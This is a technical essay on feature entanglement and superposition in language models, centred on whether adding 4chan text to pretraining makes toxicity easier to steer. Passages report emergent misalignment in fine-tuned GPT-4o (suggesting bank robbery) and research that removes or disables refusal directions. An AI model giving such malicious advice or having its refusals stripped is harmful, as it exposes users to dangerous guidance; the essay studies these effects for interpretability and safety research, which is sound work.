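The result also depends on how the researcher estimates the directions. In the earlier example, the model adds (2, 0) for toxicity and multiples of (1, 1) for informality, so the two differences of means have a cosine of 0.71. The best toxicity probe uses the direction (1, −1), and the best informality probe uses only the second number, which depends only on informality. The cosine between the probes is −0.71, so the entanglement is again 0.71. Subtracting (2, 0) from a toxic text's representation leaves the second number unchanged, so the informality probe would not detect the side effect that both estimates predict.

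When a researcher adds a vector, its side effect on a neighbouring feature is determined by the dot product between that vector and the direction from which later layers read the feature. Li and colleagues' definition of entanglement uses the same direction for adding a feature and for reading it. In their toy experiment, they found each feature's direction by training one probe for each possible last token and averaging the probes' weights over the vocabulary.

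A deeper problem is that training doesn't determine the angles between directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model, which computes the probability of the next word y after a text x as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the model's final vector for the text and γ(y) is the output vector of the word. If we multiply every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every λ(x) by the transpose of A's inverse, the two changes cancel in every dot product, so the model makes the same predictions. But the angles between the output vectors can change. For any two directions with a cosine of 0.8, some A makes them perpendicular. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the predictions, so it has the same value for both versions.

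Researchers who report an ordinary cosine therefore assume more than they usually state. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If only rotated copies count as the same model, the cosine between two directions is a property of the model, because rotations preserve angles. That no longer holds if models that differ by any invertible linear map A also count as the same. A training run does end with particular vectors, and the optimiser may favour versions in which ordinary angles are meaningful, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

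Park and colleagues propose to choose the inner product, the rule for computing dot products and angles, by what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both. A causal inner product is one under which all separable concepts are perpendicular. To find one without listing the concepts, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about the value of a separable one. This leads to

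⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension, and they have no principle for setting these, so they use the simplest choice.

Under a causal inner product, the direction for reading a concept is the same as the direction for steering it. Steering a concept also leaves the probabilities of concepts separable from it unchanged, a property that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls causal selectivity. Toxicity and sarcasm are separable because a text can be either without the other, so their overlap under this inner product would be zero by definition. But under any inner product, a space can't hold more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. If a model stores more mutually separable concepts than that, no causal inner product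 exists for all of them, and steering will unavoidably have some side effects. Li and colleagues' concern still applies in this form, although ordinary cosine similarity is a poor way to measure the overlap.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, challenges the evidence for this geometry. It argues that the perpendicular directions Park and colleagues observe appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. Random directions in high-dimensional spaces are usually close to perpendicular. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.03 in absolute value. A cosine is therefore informative only when compared with the cosines between random or unrelated directions in the same model.

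### Geometry, data and behaviour

Researchers use "entanglement" to mean at least three things, and evidence of one is often poor evidence of another. Li and colleagues mean geometric overlap, which can arise between unrelated features because the model has fewer dimensions than features.

Labels can also correlate in the data. Park and colleagues give the example of French texts that are disproportionately about men. A probe for French can become more accurate by using signs that a text is about men, and its weights will then overlap with gender even if the model represents the two separately. The same can happen with toxicity and mentions of minorities. Balanced data such as ToxiGen removes much of the correlation from the probe, but it doesn't remove an association that the model learned in pretraining.

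Finally, steering one behaviour can change another even when their directions are perpendicular, because later layers may compute the second feature from the first. For example, if early layers detect insults and later layers use that signal to determine whether the model apologises, steering along the insult direction will produce apologies.

The cause of the overlap affects whether more toxic training data would help. More toxic text might give toxicity its own direction if it overlaps with other features because it is rare and the space is crowded. But if toxicity overlaps with the names of minorities because abuse and these names occur together, more posts from 4chan are unlikely to help and could strengthen the association.

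### Group names, dialect and sentiment

Work on group names began with word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Dev's (2020) doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, treats associations between races and a scale from good to bad as errors that these vectors pick up from text. Dev tested whether classifiers built on the embeddings wrongly infer good or bad qualities from a person's nationality or religion. The thesis also covers ways to separate concepts. Some remove a whole subspace, such as the one for gender, while OSCaR makes two concept subspaces perpendicular to preserve the information in each. This resembles steering along u instead of v. However, a scale from good to bad is closer to sentiment than to toxicity, and the associations in these embeddings come from the data, not from crowding.

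The most direct evidence of which concepts overlap with toxicity is the words that toxic directions promote. The word lists from Duan and colleagues and from Uppaal and colleagues show that some of these directions encode gender or informality as well as abuse. The lists don't measure how large the overlap is, because nobody compared the directions with separate ones for gender or informality.

The evidence on dialect concerns labels and filters, such as Perspective's bias against African American English. A probe trained on Perspective's scores would inherit some of this bias, and steering with its weights could push a model away from the dialect as well as from abuse. This evidence doesn't show that the model's own representations of dialect and toxicity overlap. To test that, a researcher could collect polite texts in African American and White-aligned English, subtract one group's average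 activations from the other's, and compare the resulting direction with a toxicity direction computed from texts in a single dialect.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models learn in post-training to refuse harmful requests, so researchers can easily mistake a refusal direction for a harmfulness direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) separates the two in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Harmfulness in this paper refers to whether a request is dangerous, which has little to do with whether it is rude.

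A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few fixed tokens from its prompt template. Zhao and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. At the end of the request, activations clustered by harmfulness, and harmful requests that the model went on to answer were still grouped with other harmful requests. At the end of the template, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse. The template's final tokens seem to matter for refusal, because leaving them out lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96–100% to 59–85%, depending on the model.

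Zhao and colleagues then took a difference of means at each position to get one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was around 0.1. They call this low because refused requests have an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction and accepted requests have −0.14. But 0.1 is still several times the typical cosine between random directions in Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions, which is below 0.02, so the two directions are probably related, though only weakly.

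Despite the low cosine, steering along either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. To tell the effects apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was told to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". So the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of the request, and the refusal direction mostly makes it say no. Measuring cosines alone would have missed that these nearly perpendicular directions can both cause refusal.

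The result may also explain why Yu and colleagues failed to find a toxicity direction. Their difference of means from ToxiGen captured some refusal, which we would expect if they read the activations after the template.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ more across risk categories than refusal directions do. A single harmfulness direction is therefore an average over several kinds of harm, and its overlap with toxicity probably depends on how much hate speech is in the sample used to compute it.

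### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a direction in OpenAI's GPT-4o that responds to toxic speech and also controls many other behaviors. They were studying why a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area starts giving malicious answers in unrelated areas too. For example, after fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

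The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary entries on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and kept the 1,000 entries whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered with each entry, at strengths that made no more than 10% of the output incoherent, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled malicious answers.

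The strongest of the ten, named the toxic persona, is active mainly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their malicious answers. The entry's activity also separated all the malicious models examined from the harmless ones. It rose when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the test prompts revealed any change in behaviour.

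Most of the other nine entries relate to sarcasm, fiction or scathing reviews. Wang and colleagues compared the persona directions in pairs and found that every pair had a higher cosine similarity than random pairs, but no two directions were equivalent. Steering with the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with an entry for sarcasm and satire produced factual errors.

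Here toxicity overlaps with a whole character. In fiction and on forums, people who write abusively also tend to give bad advice, so representing the two together helps a model predict such text. Crowding is therefore unlikely to be the reason for the overlap. Removing this direction would have side effects that most developers would welcome, but they still count as entanglement, which includes any change in a neighbouring feature, even an improvement. The scores in this study measure malicious intent and support for illegal or unethical acts, not how much rude language the direction produces. The name "toxic persona" is an interpretation of the texts on which the entry is most active.

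### Side effects across behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects directly, without comparing directions. They steered three chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with five common methods. The targets were refusal, two kinds of bias and two kinds of hallucination. After each intervention they tested the models on 18 datasets and computed

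entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

over the datasets outside the targeted area. If three such scores changed by +0.10, −0.02 and 0, the result would be about 0.06. As in Li and colleagues' measure, the sign doesn't matter. But this is an average and not a maximum, and it depends on the strength of the push and the choice of tests.

Siu and colleagues use ToxiGen to test explicit bias, giving the model a toxic statement about a group and asking whether it agrees. Removing the refusal direction made Llama 3.1 8B much worse on this test but had a negligible effect on Qwen 2.5 7B, so the link between refusal and toxicity varies between models. Steering against bias worked poorly, closing less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, partly because the models already did well. It still changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated.

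Other side effects were larger. Steering made social behaviours such as flattery worse by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's answers to political questions to the left and Llama's to the right. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. Toxicity studies commonly check that a steered model still predicts ordinary text well or still answers exam questions, but a model can pass both checks even if it has become more flattering or its answers to political questions have shifted.

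The researchers limited side effects by discarding any steering setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. For refusal, steering only on prompts that resembled the target behaviour matched the strongest unfiltered effect, with side effects close to the filtered level. This worked less well for bias, because the bias prompts looked too much like ordinary ones.

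Superposition could explain these results, as Siu and colleagues hypothesise, but they didn't test it. A direct test would have to show that the steering vector overlaps with the particular features whose behaviour changed. Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that the same side effects could also come from later layers that use one feature to compute another.

### Pruning harmful generation

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for separability in a model's weights instead of its activations. They wanted to know whether one can delete a model's ability to answer harmful requests without damaging its other abilities. For each weight W and each harmful answer, they computed

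importance = W × (slope of the loss with respect to W)

where the loss measures how improbable the model finds the answer. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly minus this amount. A strongly negative importance means that deleting the weight would make the harmful answer less probable. They selected the weights with the strongest effect, removed from the selection any that were also important for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

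Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had disabled refusal and written the start of the harmful answer for the model. General abilities remained largely intact, with the greatest loss in following instructions. Deleting weights identified using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for violence. Hate speech is the only one of the five test categories that clearly involves toxic language. The harm score is higher for specific and relevant answers to harmful requests, so a rude but useless reply would count as nearly harmless.

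Orgad and colleagues then deleted different numbers of weights and plotted the drop in harmfulness against the loss of accuracy on trivia questions. If harmful generation is separable, harmfulness falls steeply at first while trivia accuracy hardly changes; otherwise, the two fall together. Alignment training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and prefer acceptable answers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, harmful generation was much more separable in the versions with this training than in the pretrained versions.

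Orgad and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B to see when this happens. After pretraining, and after fine-tuning on example answers, the apparent separability came mostly from refusal and disappeared once they disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, deleting weights impaired harmful answers even with refusal disabled. Mistral 7B Instruct, which has instruction tuning but no explicit alignment training, showed no separability when refusal was disabled. The researchers take these results as strong evidence that alignment training is the cause, but acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could rule out an effect of additional training in general.

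The pruning results from Orgad and colleagues complicate two earlier accounts. Lee and colleagues found that DPO left GPT-2's toxic value vectors in place and shifted the residual stream to avoid activating them. Orgad and colleagues agree that post-training leaves most harmful knowledge intact, since fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability that pruning had removed. But they find that alignment also changes how the model organises this ability, which the small GPT-2 may not have shown. Li and colleagues expect separability to depend on the pretraining data, whereas in the pruning experiments pretraining alone produced little of it. These two results are compatible, because Orgad and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data, and separable weights are not the same as separable directions.

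After the deletions, the models could still largely recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. The weights for recognising harm barely overlapped with those for producing it. If toxicity works the same way, a probe that detects toxic text more accurately is evidence that the model recognises toxicity better, but it doesn't show whether the model's ability to write toxic text has become easier to separate from its other behaviour.

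## Why the amount of training data affects how features are arranged

Training determines which directions a language model uses for its features. It adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the whole corpus, and a feature that occurs in one text out of a thousand has little influence on that average. Li and colleagues argue for adding toxic data for this reason, since toxic text is rare in a filtered corpus. Work on very small networks supports part of this argument, but also suggests that which features occur together can matter as much as how often each one occurs.

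### A network with more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the problem in networks small enough to draw. The input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b holds a constant offset for each feature.

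The researchers generate the inputs themselves. Each feature is zero with probability S, which they call its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how much its errors count:

loss = average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In a language model, the counterpart of importance is how much a feature helps to predict the next token.

Without the ReLU, the network puts the m most important features on perpendicular directions and drops the others. Training such a network roughly amounts to minimising

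Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls when the network represents a feature at full length, and the second grows when two directions overlap. In a linear network, the gain from an extra feature never makes up for the interference it causes.

The ReLU changes this if the features are sparse. When only feature i is active, the network should read zero for every other feature. If wⱼ has a negative cosine with wᵢ, the raw reading of feature j is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the overlap causes no error. A small positive reading also disappears if the offset bⱼ is slightly negative. Errors arise mainly when several features are active at once, which is unusual if each is rare. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. With dense features, the network represented only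 the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

Both features in these opposite pairs have an entanglement of 1, the worst possible value on Li and colleagues' measure, although the arrangement gives one of the lowest losses the network can find. A model can have a low loss and still be hard to steer cleanly because steering can push an activation past zero. If toxicity and, say, legal language had opposite directions, a strong push against toxicity would make the text read as legal. Training doesn't penalise this because no text in the corpus has a negative amount of toxicity.

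### Why a rare feature gets less room

Suppose two features have directions of length one with cosine c. Whenever one is active alone, the reading of the other is wrong by c times the active feature's value. If both are equally important, and we ignore the ReLU and the offsets, the expected cost of their overlap is proportional to

(pᵢ + pⱼ) × c²

where pᵢ is how often feature i is active. For two features that each occur in 10% of texts, this is 0.20c². For one of them and a feature that occurs in 1% of texts, it is 0.11c². An overlap with the rare feature costs little more than half as much, so the lowest total cost puts more of the overlap there.

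An example with three features in a plane shows the size of the effect. If all three are equally common, the best arrangement spaces them evenly, and every pair has an absolute cosine of 0.5. If one occurs in 1% of texts and the others in 10%, the absolute cosine between the two common features falls to about 0.28, while that between the rare feature and each common one rises to 0.60. This calculation assumes that the network represents all three at full length. A real network could also shorten the rare direction or leave it out, since failing to represent a feature increases the loss only on texts where that feature occurs.

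Elhage and colleagues saw all of this in trained networks. They started from the pentagon, with each feature active 5% of the time, and varied how often one of them was active. When it became more common, the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to one that dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs at right angles. The change is sudden because the two arrangements have separate loss curves, which cross at that frequency. Training often ended in the worse arrangement, so the researchers fitted each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss.

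If toxicity behaves like the fifth feature, a thoroughly filtered corpus could produce a model with no toxicity direction, which is worse for steering than a badly placed one. The experiment also suggests that a more common feature can end up better separated than the rest. But Elhage and colleagues say they are far from a full theory of features that differ in frequency, and that it is very unclear how much of their work applies to real networks.

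A feature's weight in the average loss is roughly its frequency multiplied by its importance, so increasing either has the same effect. Training on 4chan posts probably increases both for toxicity, because the posts contain more of it and the tone of a post on a hostile board helps predict many of its words.

### How much overlap the space forces

Li and colleagues calculate the minimum overlap from the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 in work on signals. The derivation starts with G, the table of all dot products of N vectors of length one in M dimensions, so its diagonal entries are all 1.

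The table G has at most M eigenvalues other than zero, because the directions span at most M dimensions. These eigenvalues add up to N, the sum of the diagonal, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries of G. For M numbers with a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal, here to N/M. Therefore

sum of all (vᵢ · vⱼ)² ≥ M × (N/M)² = N²/M

The diagonal accounts for N of this sum. The other N(N − 1) entries share the remainder, at least N(N − M)/M, so their average is at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M). The largest absolute cosine can't be smaller than the root mean square, which gives

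largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| ≥ √((N − M)/((N − 1)M))

With 12 features and four dimensions, this is √(8/44), or 0.43.

The derivation covers the root mean square of the cosines and the largest entanglement. The bound also holds for the average entanglement, as Li and colleagues state, but it doesn't follow from the bound on the maximum, as they say, because an average can be well below a maximum. It holds because the cosine between two features can't exceed the entanglement of either one, so the square of the cosine is at most EᵢEⱼ. Summing over all pairs shows that the square of the average entanglement is also at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M).

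Twelve directions in four dimensions can't reach 0.43, though. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (2015) explains that equality requires every pair to have the same absolute cosine and the directions to cover the space evenly. *On the rigidity of geometric and spectral properties of Grassmannian frames* (2016) notes that this is impossible for more than M(M + 1)/2 real directions in M dimensions, which is 10 in four dimensions. Above that number, the stricter orthoplex bound applies, and the largest absolute cosine must be at least 1/√M, or 0.5 here.

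Twelve directions can meet the stricter limit. *The core of a Grassmannian frame* (2022) constructs such arrangements from several complete sets of perpendicular axes, tilted so that any two axes from different sets have the same absolute cosine. In four dimensions, three such sets give 12 directions whose cosines are all 0 or 0.5 in absolute value. For Li and colleagues' toy transformer, the smallest possible maximum is therefore 0.5, and the smallest possible average is above 0.43 and at most 0.5.

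Features crowd each other far less in a space with many dimensions. As the number of features grows, the Welch bound approaches 1/√M. In 1,024 dimensions this is 0.03, even for a million features, which is also the typical cosine between two random directions. If a million directions were random, each one's nearest neighbour would be closer than that, with an absolute cosine of around 0.15. In their larger models, Li and colleagues steer the outputs of single attention heads, which have only 64 dimensions each, so the bound approaches 0.125.

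These figures are my main reason for caution about the crowding argument. If a toxicity direction had a cosine of 0.5 with an unrelated feature in a wide residual stream, lack of space would not be the cause. Training may have used the space unevenly, or the two features may be connected in the data.

Measures other than the nearest neighbour describe how evenly a model uses its room. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature, which for directions of length one is

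Dᵢ = 1 / (1 + sum of squared cosines with all other features)

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has one whole dimension, a feature in an opposite pair has half, and a feature at a corner of the pentagon has two fifths. Unlike entanglement, this measure assigns a larger share to a feature with one neighbour at a cosine of 0.8 (0.61 of a dimension) than to a feature with fifty neighbours at 0.3 (0.18).

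*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) connects this measure to the eigenvalues of the matrix F = WWᵀ. The eigenspaces of F divide the activation space into perpendicular parts, and two features interfere only through parts that they share. The paper proves that in the networks of Elhage and colleagues, each feature lies in a single eigenspace once the features use up the available capacity. The features in an eigenspace then spread over it as evenly as possible. In the pentagon, all five features share one eigenspace, whereas a triangle and an opposite pair in three dimensions occupy separate eigenspaces and don't interfere with each other. If large models were organised like this, steering against toxicity would affect only the features that share its eigenspace. The proof doesn't extend to language models, although the same calculation works for any weight matrix.

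### Markov chains in a toy transformer

Li and colleagues tested the effect of frequency in a transformer instead of an autoencoder. They trained it on sequences from three cyclic Markov chains. A Markov chain generates each token from the one before it, and a cyclic chain repeats its states in a loop. One chain might repeat A, B, C, D, and another A, C, B, D. All three use the same four tokens, so you can't tell from a single token which chain produced it. Each chain has four distinct sequences, and Li and colleagues count each of the 12 sequences as a feature.

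The four-layer transformer has a residual stream with only four dimensions, so the 12 features must share them. Li and colleagues chose one chain to be under-represented and built a series of datasets that varied how much data it contributed, as a percentage of the amount from each other chain. They trained the model ten times on each dataset with different random seeds and compared the average entanglement of the under-represented features with that of all the other features.

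The entanglement of the other features stayed at about 0.8. The under-represented features were more entangled when their chain contributed little data, but their entanglement dropped sharply toward that level as the amount grew.

The experiment shows that a shortage of data puts a feature at a disadvantage and that more data brings it to parity with other features. It doesn't show that a feature with plenty of data becomes less entangled than an ordinary one. The pentagon experiment makes this plausible for features that are more common than the rest, but Li and colleagues didn't report over-sampling a chain. It is also unclear what parity would mean in a real corpus, where some features occur in every sentence and others once in a million documents.

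Crowding also does not easily explain the value of 0.8, since the same 12 features could have had an entanglement of 0.5 each. The cause may instead be the task. In a cyclic chain, the next token depends only on the chain and the current token, so the model has little use for information about which of the chain's four sequences it is processing. The directions for those four sequences may lie close together because the model barely distinguishes them.

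The comparison with toxicity depends on which features overlap, because Li and colleagues expect a rare feature to be superposed on unrelated, more common ones. Overlap is mutual, so a common feature that closely overlaps with a rare one becomes just as entangled. If the rare features are clearly more entangled than the average common one, they must overlap with one another or with only some of the common features. Four sequences from the same badly learned chain could easily end up with nearly the same direction. The averages don't distinguish this from overlap with the other chains, but a table of the cosines between all 12 directions would.

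Under-sampling a chain lowers both a feature's share of the corpus and its number of examples, so the datasets also don't show which of the two matters.

### How many examples a linear relation needs

Real language models offer evidence that frequency affects a linear representation, though for facts and not for tone. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined relations such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", many layers of computation separate its activation for the name from its final activation for the answer. For some relations, a single linear map approximates all of these layers:

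final activation ≈ A × (activation for the name) + b

The same A and b have to work for every musician. To test a map, the researchers use it to calculate an edit to the activation for "Miles Davis" that should make the model answer "guitar". The causality score is the share of these edits that succeed, and the researchers count a score above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

Merullo and colleagues fitted a map for each of about two dozen factual relations, using eight examples per relation, and counted how often the two names in each fact appeared together in the training text. For OLMo, a family of open models, they reconstructed the exact training batches at eight points during pretraining, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They used GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, as a third case.

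In OLMo 7B, relations whose subjects and objects appeared together in the training data more than about 1,000 times on average were consistently linear. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B, and some relations below the threshold were linear too. How often the subject and object appeared together predicted linearity better than the frequency of either one. Its correlation with the causality score was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency.

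The threshold didn't depend on the stage of training. A relation that reached it after 41 billion tokens was about as linear as one that reached it after 2 trillion, even though its names were roughly fifty times as common in the text. The number of examples therefore seems to matter more for this kind of linearity than their share of the text. In the pentagon, by contrast, the space a feature gets depends on how common it is relative to its neighbours. Merullo and colleagues measured whether a relation is linear, not whether its representation overlaps with others, so the two findings are compatible.

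A model can also know a fact without representing it linearly. OLMo 7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. A model might similarly recognise toxic text without storing toxicity in a form that steering can use.

These results are correlations, and Merullo and colleagues say that they can't draw causal conclusions without pretraining models again on different data. The link was strong enough for them to estimate how often an object's name occurred in the training text, using the linear maps and the probabilities that a model assigned to correct answers. About 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. But the correlation dropped to 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a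 fruit, perhaps because counting how often two names appear together is a poor measure of how often a text expresses such a relation. Toxicity is even less tied to particular names than these relations are.

Taken literally, the thresholds wouldn't explain why toxic data helps. Li and colleagues' clean training set contains about 20 billion tokens of C4, or roughly 47 million documents. If one document in a thousand contained an insult, the model would see about 47,000 such documents, more than ten times the highest threshold. A model trained on C4 alone therefore probably has some linear representation of toxicity. If so, adding toxic text would improve an existing direction, and only an experiment that changes the training data can show by how much.

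### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues mostly worked with features that occur independently of one another, but features of text rarely do. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder on words from Wikipedia. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in 20 consecutive lines of an article. The features are the words, so the researchers know every feature and how often any two occur together.

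In this setting, overlap can help the network get a nearly correct answer for a word without setting aside much room for it. Suppose the direction for "Beatles" is so short that the word alone produces a reading of only 0.2. If the directions for "Lennon", "McCartney" and "album" each overlap with it enough to add 0.25, the reading in an article about the band is 0.95. When only one of these three words appears, without "Beatles", the offset and the ReLU can suppress the weaker false signal.

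Prieto and colleagues found this for the word "Beatles". When it was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it very badly. In real passages, the reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variation, and the surrounding words improved it in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" close to "December", so an active "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". The contributions of all 12 months nearly cancelled out when added together.

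Words with related meanings clustered most strongly when the network had few dimensions, such as 200 for the 10,000 words. With 800 dimensions the clusters weakened, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is standard for language models. To keep all the words apart and filter out interference, the network needs a direction of roughly length one for each word, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. Projecting the words onto the 800 most useful shared dimensions requires a total of only about 800, so weight decay favours it. A model may therefore fail to separate features that often occur together even when it has room to do so.

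Elhage and colleagues had also tested correlated features and got a somewhat different result. Their networks made correlated features perpendicular if there was enough room, placed them side by side if there wasn't, and merged them into a single feature when there was very little. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The artificial features came in separate correlated pairs, whereas in real text a few broad themes account for much of the variation across thousands of words, so sharing directions helps the network more.

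Frequency still mattered in the network with 800 dimensions. A purely linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that common facts are more often represented linearly. Prieto and colleagues describe their setting as deliberately simple and don't fully explain when a network filters out interference and when it uses it.

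Ivanov and colleagues call interference incidental when a model reuses the same dimensions for unrelated features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. They call it structural when the overlap reflects a relationship in the data, as with the days of the week. More examples of a rare feature should reduce only incidental interference, because confusing that feature with unrelated ones then adds more to the training loss.

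### Insults and group names

None of these toy experiments used toxic text, so applying their results to a corpus with 4chan posts is an inference. Insults and the names of minority groups often occur together in 4chan posts, so adding these posts changes both the frequency of toxicity and its correlation with group names.

An invented example shows how large the second change could be. Suppose 1% of clean documents are toxic, 1% mention a certain group, and 5% of those that mention the group are toxic. On /pol/, suppose 37% of posts are toxic, the share that Papasavva and colleagues measured with Perspective, 10% mention the group, and 70% of those that mention it are toxic. If /pol/ posts make up a tenth of the documents, the share of all documents that are toxic rises from 1% to 4.6%. But among documents that mention the group, the toxic share rises from 5% to 39%, and the correlation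 between mentioning the group and being toxic rises from 0.04 to 0.23.

With both changes, the toxicity feature should move away from unrelated features, such as those for a programming language or a sport, but towards the feature for the group's name. A model trained on this mixture could then be easier to steer in general, but steering it against toxicity could also suppress neutral mentions of the group. Overall entanglement might rise or fall, because a different feature could become toxicity's nearest neighbour.

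The overlap between group names and insults may not increase, because most of the words on /pol/ are not group names, many insults there have other targets, and the clean documents still contain plenty of neutral mentions. A model that did not distinguish names from insults would predict those documents badly. A wide residual stream also has room to represent the two separately, as Elhage and colleagues' networks did with correlated features when they had room. I think the outcome depends mostly on how strongly weight decay and the correlation favour a shared direction, and experiments on toy networks cannot determine that for a language model.

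Better probe accuracy wouldn't settle the question either, because a probe can be accurate even if the underlying directions are close together, as in the earlier example with informality. A more direct test would compare models trained with different shares of 4chan data. Researchers could compute a toxicity direction from insults that mention no group, and a direction for each group from friendly sentences with and without its name. If the cosine similarity between the toxicity direction and the group directions grew with the share of 4chan data, the toxic text would be strengthening the association between toxicity and those groups.

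The same reasoning suggests a different mixture of training data. Li and colleagues added 4chan posts while keeping the amount of clean text constant, so abusive mentions of minorities increased but neutral ones hardly did. To get the benefit of more frequent toxic text without correlating toxicity with minorities, developers could add toxic posts that mention no group, or balance the abusive mentions with friendly text about the same groups.

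## What changes inside a model trained on more toxic text

After experimenting with a toy transformer, Li and colleagues pretrained a series of small language models on the same clean text with increasing amounts of 4chan text added. Probes detected toxicity slightly more accurately in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the model trained on none. They conclude that the toxic text made the representation of toxicity less entangled. But entanglement depends on the angles between feature directions, and they report no angles for these models.

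### The training runs

Li and colleagues trained OLMo's 1-billion-parameter architecture from scratch on six data mixtures. One contained only C4. The others had the same amount of C4 plus enough 4chan text to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the mixture. Because the amount of C4 stayed constant, a loss of clean text can't explain any harm to the models. They trained on each mixture twice, with different random seeds, and each run took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They included 25% to make sure that the best share fell inside the range, and they don't recommend a share that high.

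The percentages don't quite match the token counts. The corpus grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion, so the largest version contains 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan text, which is 21.8% of the whole corpus or 27.9% of the clean part. An exact 25% would require a total of 26.8 billion tokens if measured against the whole corpus, or 25.1 billion if measured against the clean part. Li and colleagues write about shares of the pretraining corpus, so they probably mean the whole. The difference is small for the 10% mixture, which worked best with steering, because 4chan text would make up either 10% or 9.1% of that corpus.

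Perspective scores from Papasavva and colleagues suggest that 37% of posts are toxic. If that is right and toxic posts are about as long as the others, they make up 8% to 9% of the largest corpus.

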